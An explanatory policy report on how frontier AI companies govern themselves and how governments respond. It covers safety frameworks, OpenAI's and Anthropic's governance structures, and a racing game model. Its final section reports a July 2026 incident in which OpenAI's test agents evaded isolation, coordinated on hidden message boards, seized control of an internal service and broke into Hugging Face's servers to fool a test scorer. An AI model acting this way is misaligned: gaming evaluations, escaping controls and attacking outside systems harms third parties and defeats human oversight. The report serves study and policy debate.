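# Government intervention in frontier AI when company self-governance fails

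## How AI companies govern themselves, how that fails, and what governments can do

A small number of companies train the most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Policy writers call these companies frontier developers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known; Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI are among the others. Most are based in the United States, which has no federal statute written for such models, so the companies have largely decided for themselves which dangers to test for and when to hold a model back. This voluntary governance consists of the corporate structures, published policies and public pledges that developers use to limit themselves without a legal duty to do so.

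Since 2023 governments have begun to step in where voluntary governance falls short, and by late 2026 some AI companies were asking them to go further. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, set out principles for a law. According to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios report, he suggested that the government should have authority to block training or releases. The same day, OpenAI's founders argued for shared limits on how far AI may surpass people. Eleven weeks after Amodei's first appeal of this kind, no new law had followed. Throughout the dispute, it is in question whether incidents and public distrust make governments act, and whether oversight then restores trust. In *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance*, Beier and MacCarthy (2026) expect that swift legislation would restore it.

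### Three kinds of voluntary governance

Corporate structure determines who can overrule whom inside a company. OpenAI developed under the control of a nonprofit board with a charitable mission. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a legal form that lets directors weigh a stated public purpose against profit.

A safety framework is a published policy that states which dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Under Anthropic's September 2023 framework, the company would add stricter safeguards against misuse and against theft of a model's weights if the model passed a set level of skill in, for example, the biology needed for weapons. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who obtains them has the model. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within months. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*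 (2025), from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, counted twelve published frameworks. Nine of them give conditions for halting a planned release, and eight give conditions for halting development.

In a joint pledge, several companies make the same promises, usually at a government's invitation. Seven companies made eight commitments to the White House in July 2023, covering areas from testing to the protection of weights, and nine more companies signed over the following year. Sixteen companies initially signed the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), and four joined later. Each agreed to publish a safety framework, and many of the twelve frameworks came from that agreement. In the autumn of 2026, the White House and several developers released a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier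 AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomes it as a path towards a self-regulatory standard and notes that it too is voluntary.

The companies write these commitments, define the risks and choose the tests. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a comparison of AI governance regimes, adds that they revise the commitments alone and don't have to justify their safety decisions to any outside body.

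### Four ways of failing

A company can withdraw its promise. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if safety work fell too far behind, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

Investors or staff can override a company's governance structure. OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 but reinstated him within days under pressure from investors and staff. An essay in Lawfare, a journal of law and security, cited the episode as evidence of the shortcomings of self-regulation.

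A company can also keep a promise that is too weak to do much. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. Most of the companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" even for steps as serious as pausing development, and a company can honour such wording while doing almost anything. The criteria are demanding for such a young field, and the scores measure what the documents contain, not what the companies do. But a company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 51%, so the demanding criteria are not the only reason for the low scores.

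Outsiders may be unable to tell whether a company kept its word. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked for public evidence that the sixteen signatories had done what they promised. The average score was 53% overall but 17% on the security of model weights, where eleven companies scored zero. A zero means the researchers found no public evidence, not that the company had no security. Nobody had set up a mechanism to check compliance, and most of the pledges did not require companies to publish proof, which a company may have good reasons to withhold when it concerns its defences.

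Outright breaches of commitments belong in the same category, because they come to light only when someone can see them. At the Bletchley summit in 2023, four developers agreed to let the British government test models before release. The public learned from an April 2024 Politico report, cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*, that three of the four had not yet given that access.

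### What governments can do

The possible government responses run roughly from light to heavy. Most of the American examples below come from *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026).

| Response | What the state compels | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | A developer publishes its safety framework | California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act |
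| Incident reporting | A developer tells officials about critical safety failures | The same two laws |
| Outside audit | An independent evaluator tests the models or checks the practices | An Illinois law that will require developers to hire auditors |
| Supervised self-regulation | An industry body writes and enforces rules under a government agency | A proposal by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, on the pattern of the American brokers' regulator FINRA |
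| Licensing or blocking power | An agency can refuse or halt training, internal use or release | Amodei's proposal of November 2026 |
| Limits on training | Every developer keeps below a ceiling, or to a set pace | Amodei's suggested wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model may help to build the next |
| Prohibition | Nobody may build a given class of system | A proposed ban in Congress |

The order is only approximate. An agency that grants every licence constrains a company less than an auditor whose failing grades appear in newspapers. A government may also use a heavy measure without trying lighter ones first. In June 2026, for example, the Commerce Department used export controls, a tool made for other purposes, to force Anthropic to suspend access to its newest models. It lifted the restriction within weeks after informal negotiation.

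Heavier measures usually depend on lighter ones. Ramzanali and Lenhart point out that FINRA functions because Congress wrote the securities laws it enforces and a federal agency approves its work. A light measure alone can also leave a failure uncorrected. California can fine a company up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is still legally unclear. If a developer's framework is vague enough, few actions would violate it. Disclosure helps outsiders see whether a company kept its promise, but strengthening that promise requires a standard from outside the company.

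In *AI Regulation*, Ho is more cautious about disclosure, registration (a duty to notify an agency that a model exists), licensing and auditing. Ho warns that lawyers propose rules that may be technically impossible, while computer scientists propose fixes that may be illegal.

### Four meanings of openness

Most of these measures promise openness of some sort, and people use the word for four separate things.

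Anthropic decides what the public reads in its risk reports. Under its revised policy, it publishes these reports every three to six months but reserves the right to redact them for reasons of law, intellectual property, public safety or privacy (Anthropic, 2026).

Companies can give a regulator information that is too sensitive to publish, such as the details of a security failure. The public then has to trust the regulator instead of the company.

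Outside evaluators can learn things a company doesn't publish if they are given access. Anthropic let METR review internal data and interview staff in 2026, and METR estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report. Outsiders could hardly have worked that out from published documents. But METR had this access because Anthropic invited it, and a company can stop inviting evaluators. A commentary in Fortune (2026) objects to this dependence and argues that independent verification would also give insurers a basis for pricing AI risk. Amodei now wants the law to place evaluators inside companies with "employee-like access".

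When a developer releases a model's weights, anyone can download and run the model, and people with the necessary skill can alter it. This helps evaluators. METR, for example, tested models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen with no company involvement. But releasing the weights reveals little about how the developer makes decisions, and nobody can recall the copies. Ya Libnan reports a long-standing worry that customised versions may keep few guardrails. A developer can therefore be open with its weights and closed about everything else, or the reverse.

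In this context, policy writers use "openness mandate" to mean a legal duty to reveal information about models, risks or incidents to the public, a regulator or approved outsiders. It does not require companies to release weights. In the White House pledges of 2023, companies in fact committed to guard the weights of unreleased models.

### Why a company might want a rule against itself

When Anthropic dropped its pause pledge, one of its executives said it made little sense to bind the company alone "if competitors are blazing ahead". A simple game with hypothetical numbers illustrates this logic.

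Two developers, A and B, each choose to hold back (to test longer and release later) or to race.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| A races | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 3 by holding back too and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by holding back and 1 by racing. Racing is better for A by 1 in both cases, and the same is true for B. So both race and get 1 each, though both would prefer the 3 they would each get if both held back, which neither can bring about alone.

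Now suppose that a law requires restraint. Let *p* be the chance that the regulator detects a company that races, and *F* the fine, in the same units as the payoffs. Racing then pays 4 − *pF* against a restrained rival and 1 − *pF* against a racing one, while holding back still pays 3 and 0. Holding back is the better choice in both cases once

*pF* > 1.

With a fine of 5, the regulator has to catch more than one offender in five. If it catches one in ten, the expected fine is 0.5 and both companies race as before. The expected fine is the chance of detection, *p*, multiplied by the fine, *F*, so deterrence requires both. Openness mandates raise *p* and penalties raise *F*, while a voluntary pledge typically has a low *p* and no fine.

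The size of the fine also matters. If one unit in the table stood for a billion dollars, a $1 million fine would be 0.001 units, and the expected penalty would be a thousand times too small even if every violation were detected. For comparison, Anthropic raised $81 billion when it sold shares to the public in November 2026.

Customers and recruits, like a state that imposes a fine, can punish a company that races. They can also reward one that holds back, and Anthropic is relying heavily on this. thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* quotes Amodei as saying that he asks new employees to tell the firms they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic, and that those firms then take an interest in the practice. If such rewards were worth more than 1, the companies would need no law. There is a little evidence that holding back is rewarded. On 30 November 2026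 Anthropic announced that it would delay training its next model by at least six weeks, and its shares closed almost 16% higher that day. One day's share price proves very little, but the rise suggests a reward above the zero in the table. thezvi objects that a company which leads by example has to stay near the front, and so pushes its rivals to race as well.

Repetition could also help. Suppose the companies play many rounds, each sees what the other did, and one act of racing makes the rival race in every later round. Restraint is then the better choice for any company that values each round at more than a third of the one before. This again depends on openness. It also fails if a company expects to win permanently in a single round, which is a real possibility if AI systems could build more capable ones with little human help.

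### What the game leaves out

A government that can detect and fine violations at home can't do the same to foreign rivals. Amodei estimates that American models are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* cites a Mozilla estimate that the leading closed American models are just over four months ahead of their open-weight competitors, many of them Chinese. The shorter the lead, the less restraint a government can require at home before the race continues elsewhere. States face much the same competitive pressure as companies. Just Security's *The Tragedy of AI Governance* describes most of them as wary of strict regulation because they fear innovation will move abroad.

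The game also assumes that the rule is right and that the regulator can tell who broke it, and both assumptions are doubtful. Anthropic reports that it often could not establish whether its own models had crossed its biological threshold, and a regulator would have the same difficulty. If the regulator wrongly fines a restrained company with probability *q*, restraint is the better choice only when (*p* − *q*)*F* > 1. With a fine of 5 and a 30% chance of detection, the rule works if no restrained companies are fined but fails if 15% are. A larger fine restores the incentive, but it also takes more from companies fined by mistake.

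*How Not to Embarrass the Future* (Dickinson and Frazier, 2025) favors waiting, because good policy comes from experience and early laws cut the learning short. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) replies that industries, including fossil fuels in the 1980s, have used calls for more evidence to delay regulation, so the first rules should be ones that produce evidence. In terms of the game, this reply seems stronger for disclosure and audits, which can raise *p* and lower *q* at the same time. It is weaker for a ban, because a ban leaves less to learn from.

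Finally, the regulator may not be impartial. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, calls Amodei's plan regulatory capture, because large laboratories can absorb fixed costs that small firms cannot. According to Ramzanali and Lenhart, Anthropic privately shared with lawmakers a draft bill that would let companies pay the evaluators who check their models. Anthropic has since promised to rewrite parts of it. Evaluators paid by the company may check less carefully, which would lower *p*. For the company that obeys, unequal enforcement is worse than weak enforcement. If the regulator spares A but deters B, A races and gets 4, while B holds back and gets 0.

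## OpenAI's nonprofit control and Anthropic's pause pledge

OpenAI and Anthropic each accepted a limit that most companies would refuse. OpenAI placed its business under a charity, and Anthropic promised in writing to stop scaling up its models if its safeguards fell behind. The charity lost its first open conflict with the business in November 2023, and in October 2025 two state attorneys general used charity law to set conditions on OpenAI's restructuring. Anthropic rewrote its promise in February 2026. Charity law doesn't apply to Anthropic, which has no charitable parent.

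### A charity in charge of a business

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as people across most kinds of work, benefits all humanity. In 2019 it set up a for-profit subsidiary to raise money from investors and capped the profits they could make. In its announcement, OpenAI wrote that the nonprofit's board would control the subsidiary, and that the subsidiary's main duty was to advance the OpenAI Charter, a short statement of principles, ahead of investors' returns. Every investor and employee signed an agreement accepting this priority.

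In an ordinary company, the shareholders elect the directors, so directors who sacrifice profit risk losing their seats. OpenAI's nonprofit had no shareholders, so an investor could put billions of dollars into the company and still have no vote on who ran it. This removed investors' usual legal means of enforcing their interests, but the company still needed their money, and its staff could still leave.

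### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed Altman, the chief executive. In a statement published by OpenAI, the board said he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", which hindered it in its duties, but it gave no examples. Microsoft, the largest investor, offered jobs to Altman and to colleagues who wanted to follow him, and nearly all the employees threatened to leave. Altman returned within five days and had secured a friendlier board, as Fortune (2023) reported. Bret Taylor, a former chair of Twitter, became its chair, and Larry Summers, a former Treasury secretary, joined. Adam D'Angelo was the only previous director certain to stay. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two of the directors who had dismissed Altman, left.

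The old board still had its legal powers. Marcus, in *Disturbing and misleading efforts to defame Helen Toner through misdirection*, points out that the directors chose to restore Altman and give up control rather than let the company dissolve, which he takes as a sign of their good faith. They could have refused, but would then have governed a company with almost no staff.

### What Toner and McCauley concluded

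In May 2024, Toner and McCauley argued in The Economist that self-governance can't reliably withstand the pressure of profit, so governments must regulate. *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members* (Kachwala, 2024) reports that they stood by their dismissal of Altman, which they saw as part of their duty to provide independent oversight. They also pointed out that Altman had since regained a board seat and that senior safety staff had left.

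OpenAI was a favourable test for self-governance. Few companies have a board with no duty to make money for investors, and fewer have one that will dismiss a successful chief executive. OpenAI's board did so, but the dismissal lasted less than a week, so boards with weaker powers will probably do no better.

Taylor and Summers replied in the same magazine a few days later. The new board had commissioned a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents. Taylor and Summers wrote that the review had found that the dismissal did not arise from concerns about product safety, the pace of development, the company's finances, or its statements to investors, customers or business partners. They also wrote that they had found Altman "highly forthcoming" in six months of almost daily contact. They agreed with Toner and McCauley that AI needs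 effective regulation.

That list omits the old board's complaint that Altman had not been candid with the board itself. Toner said on a podcast that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. Taylor and Summers answered that the underlying model had already been available for more than eight months. Their answer doesn't explain why nobody told the board, though it may explain why nobody thought the launch important. According to OpenAI's summary of the review, the old board acted within its discretion, but Altman's conduct did not require his removal. OpenAI published only the summary, so outsiders can't settle the question.

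Whoever was right about Altman, the public can't rely on a check that fails whenever the staff side with the chief executive. The evidence that profit caused the failure is weaker. Many employees held a financial stake in the company, but they may also have trusted Altman or resented a board that wouldn't explain itself, and one episode can't separate these causes. More of the staff might have accepted the decision if the directors had published their evidence.

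The employees' threat to move to Microsoft is a better argument for regulation. Moving would have put them beyond the board's authority, but a statute covering both companies would still have applied to them.

### What the attorneys general required

The government response came through a different dispute. By late 2024 OpenAI wanted a structure that would attract more investment. According to Not For Private Gain, a coalition that campaigned against the plan, OpenAI's first proposal would have created a typical public benefit corporation and an entirely separate nonprofit that gave money away and had no stated role in AI safety.

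Neither attorney general needed an AI law to intervene. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits, and OpenAI's mission defines its beneficiaries as "all of humanity". The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) is based on a state law that lets the office supervise charitable assets, including those of out-of-state nonprofits that do business in California. In both states, the question was whether the charity would lose anything it held for the public, including control of the business.

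Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened her review in October 2024 and hired outside lawyers and an investment bank, Moelis, to examine the deal. She worked with California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. In May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. Jennings's office says she and Bonta prompted the decision. Campaigners were pressing for the same result, so the attorneys general may not deserve all the credit, but only they could have gone to court with the state's authority on behalf of the charity's beneficiaries.

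OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation. Before agreeing not to object, the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained written commitments about who controls the company and who can halt its model releases.

The Foundation's board alone appoints the directors of OpenAI Group, and it can remove them. It holds this power through special shares called Class N. The Foundation must also approve in writing before the company changes its mission, sells itself or its main assets, or, with some exceptions, creates new shares that carry votes for directors. These rights last as long as the Foundation keeps its Class N shares, and under the memorandum, the Foundation's board decides whether to give them up.

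On matters of safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not the financial interests of stockholders. This is stricter than the usual duty of directors in a public benefit corporation.

The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation, not to the company. Its chair, Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the company's board, but he can attend all its meetings and has access to the same information as its directors. The committee can require safety measures, "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. A contract between the Foundation and the company is supposed to give the committee the right to approve the company's actions on safety and security.

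The wording of the approval right most clearly covers releases. A power to halt releases could not have prevented the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during an internal test. The right may also cover training and internal use, but OpenAI has not published the contract that defines it.

California must receive at least 21 days' written notice before the Foundation consents to any of four things:

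- a change of control of the company;
- a change to its mission;
- a charter amendment that removes the Foundation's sole right to appoint directors or materially weakens its special shares;
- a move of either headquarters out of California.

The Foundation must also notify California before it materially changes the safety committee's authority, and Delaware must receive advance notice of significant changes in governance. The state cannot veto a deal, but notice gives it about three weeks to examine the deal and ask a court to stop it, which is much easier than undoing it afterwards. California can hire experts for the examination at the Foundation's expense.

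The memorandum also requires the company to publish a yearly report on its progress towards the mission, and its senior managers to be available to meet the attorney general's staff every quarter. In the previous section's game, these duties raise the chance of detection but do less to raise the penalty, because the memorandum sets no fines and sends disputes to a court in San Francisco. The headquarters clause shows that California had its own interests in the deal. The memorandum's opening pages praise the jobs and tax revenue that OpenAI brings to the state, and a state may hesitate to sue a company it is anxious to keep.

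### Whether the Foundation uses its control

Critics doubted from the start that these powers would matter. In The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. CalMatters (2025) asked OpenAI what would protect the Foundation's independence and received no answer.

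In May 2026 Kolter testified in court that his committee had twice formally requested a model's delay, that its questions had delayed other models, and that the company had not resisted. Not For Private Gain (2026), which reports the testimony, finds it encouraging but notes that outsiders don't know which models were delayed or what worried the committee. Weissman's claim now looks too strong. The difference from 2023 may be that a delay threatens the staff far less than losing their chief executive does. An oversight body may therefore keep its power longer if it often makes modest interventions, such as delays, than if it makes a single drastic one.

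The coalition also checked twenty commitments against public information in September 2026. By its ratings, OpenAI had complied with five, and it presumed compliance with eight more because it found no evidence to the contrary. It rated three as potentially broken, one as partly met and one as uncertain, and two were not yet due. The coalition opposed the restructuring, which may have made its ratings harsher. The number of presumptions is more informative than the ratings. For most of the commitments, the public can't tell whether OpenAI is keeping its word. The attorneys general may know more from their private meetings.

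One of the three potential breaches concerns the resources the company owes the Foundation. Kolter's committee consists of part-time directors, and the coalition found no sign that anyone on the Foundation's staff works on oversight of the company. Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and described the nonprofit as a grantmaking organization. That description does not mention supervision, but the attorneys general had bargained for a nonprofit that supervises the company's safety work, even if the company may do most of that work itself.

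The boards also overlap. OpenAI's *Our structure* lists eleven Foundation directors, nine of whom also sit on the company's board. If the Foundation voted on removing the company's directors, most of the voters would be deciding on their own removal. Under the agreements, by late October 2026 a second director, in addition to Kolter, had to serve on the Foundation's board but not the company's.

Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who helped develop the standard method of training models on human feedback, joined the Foundation's board in September. TuttoTech's *Paul Christiano entra nel consiglio OpenAI* (2026) reports that he attends the company's board meetings only as a non-voting observer. This appears to satisfy Delaware, which asked for at least two such directors. California's agreement with OpenAI asks for one "current" director besides Kolter. Christiano was not a director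 when OpenAI signed it, but an outsider with his expertise seems to serve the purpose at least as well.

Christiano, a member of the committee, writes in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) that the AI industry, including OpenAI, is not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He adds that his joining the board is not an endorsement of OpenAI's safety practices, and that the world should judge developers by behaviour that outsiders can verify.

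The Foundation now also has a financial interest in the company. It received 26% of OpenAI Group, worth about $130 billion at the time, and a right to more shares if the price rises more than tenfold after fifteen years. The money will pay for its charitable work. But holding back a profitable model could cost the Foundation billions of dollars, a loss the directors must disregard when deciding safety matters.

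### The court that did not decide

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it $38 million in its early years, asked a federal court for much more than the attorneys general had obtained. In *Musk v. Altman*, he accused Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, of turning a charity into a moneymaking business without his knowledge. According to Ruwitch (2026), he wanted up to $150 billion paid to the nonprofit, both men removed, and the for-profit company dismantled. The states' agreement did not block his suit, because the memorandum does not affect other lawsuits.

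On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony, a nine-person jury took two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it the same day (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). Fortune (2026) notes that the jury did not rule on whether OpenAI had violated its original nonprofit structure. No court has therefore ruled on the merits of the restructuring, and Musk said he would appeal.

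The University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* concludes that private individuals cannot be relied on to enforce a charity's duties. Musk had money, a personal history with the charity and a rival AI company, and he still lost because he sued too late. That leaves the attorneys general as the main enforcers. Jennings has said her office is "not shy" about going to court.

The one useful result of the trial was that the public learned, from testimony under oath, about the safety committee's two delays and Taylor's view of the nonprofit. OpenAI had not volunteered this information.

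### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic has the Long-Term Benefit Trust in place of a controlling charity. Its trustees have no financial stake in the company. The Trust is designed to have five trustees with experience in fields such as AI safety, national security and public policy. Its current chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, comes from global health. When Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public in the autumn of 2026, it had to describe the Trust's powers in detail in the prospectus required by American securities law.

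The Trust holds a single Class T share, which lets it elect and remove a majority of Anthropic's directors. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds the Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the remaining directors, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. The public's shares carry the other 49.9%. Each founder has one vote on how to use the Class F share, so any four founders can decide those elections, and public investors can't elect anyone the founders oppose. The listing therefore left the Trust's main power in place and protected the founders from being outvoted by the new shareholders.

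The Trust's power is indirect, however. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that the trustees can't dismiss Dario Amodei themselves and would have to replace directors, then wait for the new directors to do it. The Class T share generally carries no vote on other shareholder matters and gives the trustees no direct say over whether the company trains or releases a model. Trustees who forced out a founder would face the same danger as OpenAI's board did in 2023, or perhaps a worse one. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* notes that the seven founders have stayed together since they left OpenAI in 2020.

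Because the Trust elects most of Anthropic's directors, Nasdaq classes the company as a "controlled company" and exempts it from some governance rules, including the rule that only independent directors may sit on the committee that nominates directors. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, the chief executive's sister, on that committee. The prospectus also provides for the possibility that the Class T share ceases to exist. The directors would then still have to follow the company's public benefit purpose, but nobody independent of the shareholders would choose them.

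| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Body above the company's board | OpenAI Foundation | Long-Term Benefit Trust |
| Directors it chooses | All | A majority |
| Its financial stake | 26% when the restructuring closed | None |
| Its direct power over a model | A committee can halt the release | None |
| Who can enforce the public purpose in court | Two attorneys general, and stockholders | Stockholders |

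The last row matters most for government. Under Delaware law, only stockholders can sue a public benefit corporation for failing to balance profit against its stated purpose. They need at least 2% of the shares if the company is private, but a holding worth $2 million is enough if it is listed. At the $1.5 trillion valuation that Reuters expected for Anthropic, 2% would have cost $30 billion, so the listing allowed thousands of investors to sue who could not have done so before. Most of them bought the shares to make money, though, so they have little reason to sue a company for putting profit ahead of its purpose.

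### The pause pledge and its replacement

In the first version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, Anthropic committed to pause scaling or delay deployment whenever its ability to build larger models exceeded its ability to meet the safeguards required for their level of danger. The commitment depended little on what rivals did, because Anthropic anticipated loosening the limits only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state recklessly building dangerous AI. Later versions widened the exception to cover other developers who passed a dangerous threshold without comparable protections.

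Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, made the exception central. If Anthropic lacks a significant lead over its competitors, it no longer promises to pause. It replaced the fixed trigger with a published roadmap of safety goals and regular reports on the risks of its models.

Suppose Anthropic's safeguards are six weeks behind schedule. Under the 2023 pledge, it would have to pause for those six weeks, regardless of its rivals' progress. Under the new approach, it would have time for the delay if it led its rivals by three months, but with a two-week lead it could continue development and report the risk.

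Anthropic's main reason was that if it stopped while less careful developers continued, it would lose its influence over how the industry handles dangerous capabilities. It also said that its thresholds were difficult to apply, and argued that a company could not build some of the strongest safeguards alone. A rule that binds every developer would address the concern about competitors, and Anthropic has since drafted a federal bill.

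These are serious reasons, including the difficulty with thresholds, since a promise nobody can apply gives little protection. But under the new condition, Anthropic no longer has to pause when the race is closest, which is when the temptation to cut corners is strongest. Anthropic also judges its own lead, though it can only guess at what its rivals have not released. The condition is a poor model for other developers too, because if they all adopted it, none would have to stop in a close race. Under the 2023 pledge, had they all adopted and kept it, every developer would have stopped when its safeguards fell behind. Anthropic's defenders can fairly answer that its rivals' frameworks were too loosely worded to bind them to the old pledge.

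Toner and McCauley had predicted something close to this, although nobody forced Anthropic to change course as the staff had forced OpenAI. Anthropic changed its policy through its own procedure, under which the board approves revisions after consulting the Trust. No outsider had a right to object. The attorneys general had no charity to protect, and a stockholder would have struggled to show that a more competitive policy breached a duty to balance several interests. California's disclosure law allows penalties for a developer that breaks its published framework, but it doesn't prevent the developer from publishing a weaker one.

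OpenAI's voluntary Preparedness Framework requires the company to stop developing a model that reaches a critical level of capability in areas such as cyberattack. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to comply with California's law and the European Union's code of practice. Not For Private Gain found that the new document leaves out the duty to stop and largely covers only models that outsiders can use. OpenAI would thus face legal penalties for breaking the weaker framework, but its commitment to stop development remains voluntary.

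The stronger text had its first real test within months. When OpenAI's Astra model approached the critical level in cyber operations, the company paused some of its training and testing. It restarted its largest training run on 28 August, before it had updated the framework to state which safeguards a critical model needs, although the framework calls for that update before any model reaches the level. The coalition complains that OpenAI was improvising. By then OpenAI had promised an update and added protections such as isolated testing environments, so it did show restraint, but it was still writing the rules for critical models.

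In November 2026, Anthropic decided to delay training its next model, though it had not pledged to do so. This is evidence that a company can hold back without having promised to. But Anthropic chose the length of the delay itself, and only the reaction of its investors and the public could stop it from ending the delay early.

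## The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face and the official response

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company whose platform developers use to share models, data and code. An agent is an AI model that carries out long tasks on its own, using tools such as a command line or a web browser. Nobody had told these agents to attack anyone. In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI called the break-in the first known case of a group of automated agents acting offensively without authorisation. Within four months the incident had led to a Senate hearing, a subpoena from California and a new caucus in the House of Representatives, but no federal law.

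### Two months of warnings

Agents first bypassed OpenAI's controls in May. During training runs, agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart left notes for one another in an internal software service, and by 26 May some had used the service to reach the internet. An internal team saw signs of both the notes and the internet access around then. The leaders who handled later problems with the same service did not know how much the agents were communicating.

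On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to a cybersecurity test whose agents were using the service as a message board, and advised that the test could continue. A week later the agents' traffic made the service unavailable, and on 5 July responders found that someone or something had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI repaired the service, which incidentally wiped the message board, and resumed the tests on 7 July.

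The next day agents set up a new board and got back onto the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, ran code on dozens of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face announced a security incident on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer, to find out whether the incident had affected OpenAI's data. On 20 July, while following up an alert about its internal systems, OpenAI discovered that the intruders were probably its own agents. It told Hugging Face the same day and the public on 21 July (OpenAI, 2026).

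According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on them. In its public summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI concedes that some early signals should have triggered an earlier response.

### What the agents were after

The fullest account of the agents' conduct is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two of METR's staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and written reasoning. They found that about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of those 1,200 joined the attack.

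In the test, ExploitGym, an agent must break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string of characters as proof. Some of the tasks are unintentionally impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Those 198 tasks, 22% of the test, made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

Agents that were stuck looked for ways to cheat. They soon worked out how to produce the strings without doing the tasks, but their written reasoning shows that they expected the scoring program to check how they had obtained them. So they went to Hugging Face for clues about how the scorer worked, in order to fool it. METR judges that their main motive was to learn about the scorer rather than to steal answers. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, and the attack did not improve the agents' scores.

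In METR's account, OpenAI had trained the main model to be persistent and to work with other agents, and then gave it some tasks that nobody could complete. The account describes no machine that wanted power and no criminal user, so a law against the criminal misuse of AI would not have helped. Some agents refused to join the attack, and one called the conduct on the board "clearly unethical". Others noted that the attack was outside their task but carried on.

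METR itself points out most of the investigation's limits. The investigators had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. They focused on 7 to 13 July, so they did not examine the warnings in May or OpenAI's handling of the incident. OpenAI could redact anything that was not already public, although METR says that no unexplained redaction was important to its conclusions. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. It stands by its findings but admits that the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators influenced some of its editing decisions. This is another drawback of relying on companies to invite investigators in.

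### Which safeguards failed, and what OpenAI stopped

OpenAI deliberately ran the tests without the instructions, filters and automatic reviewers it uses with the models it sells, because it wanted to measure what the models could do at full strength. This is a reasonable way to measure a dangerous ability, but it left the test's isolation as the main barrier. When OpenAI later repeated the test with ChatGPT's normal setup, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor that could exceed 100.

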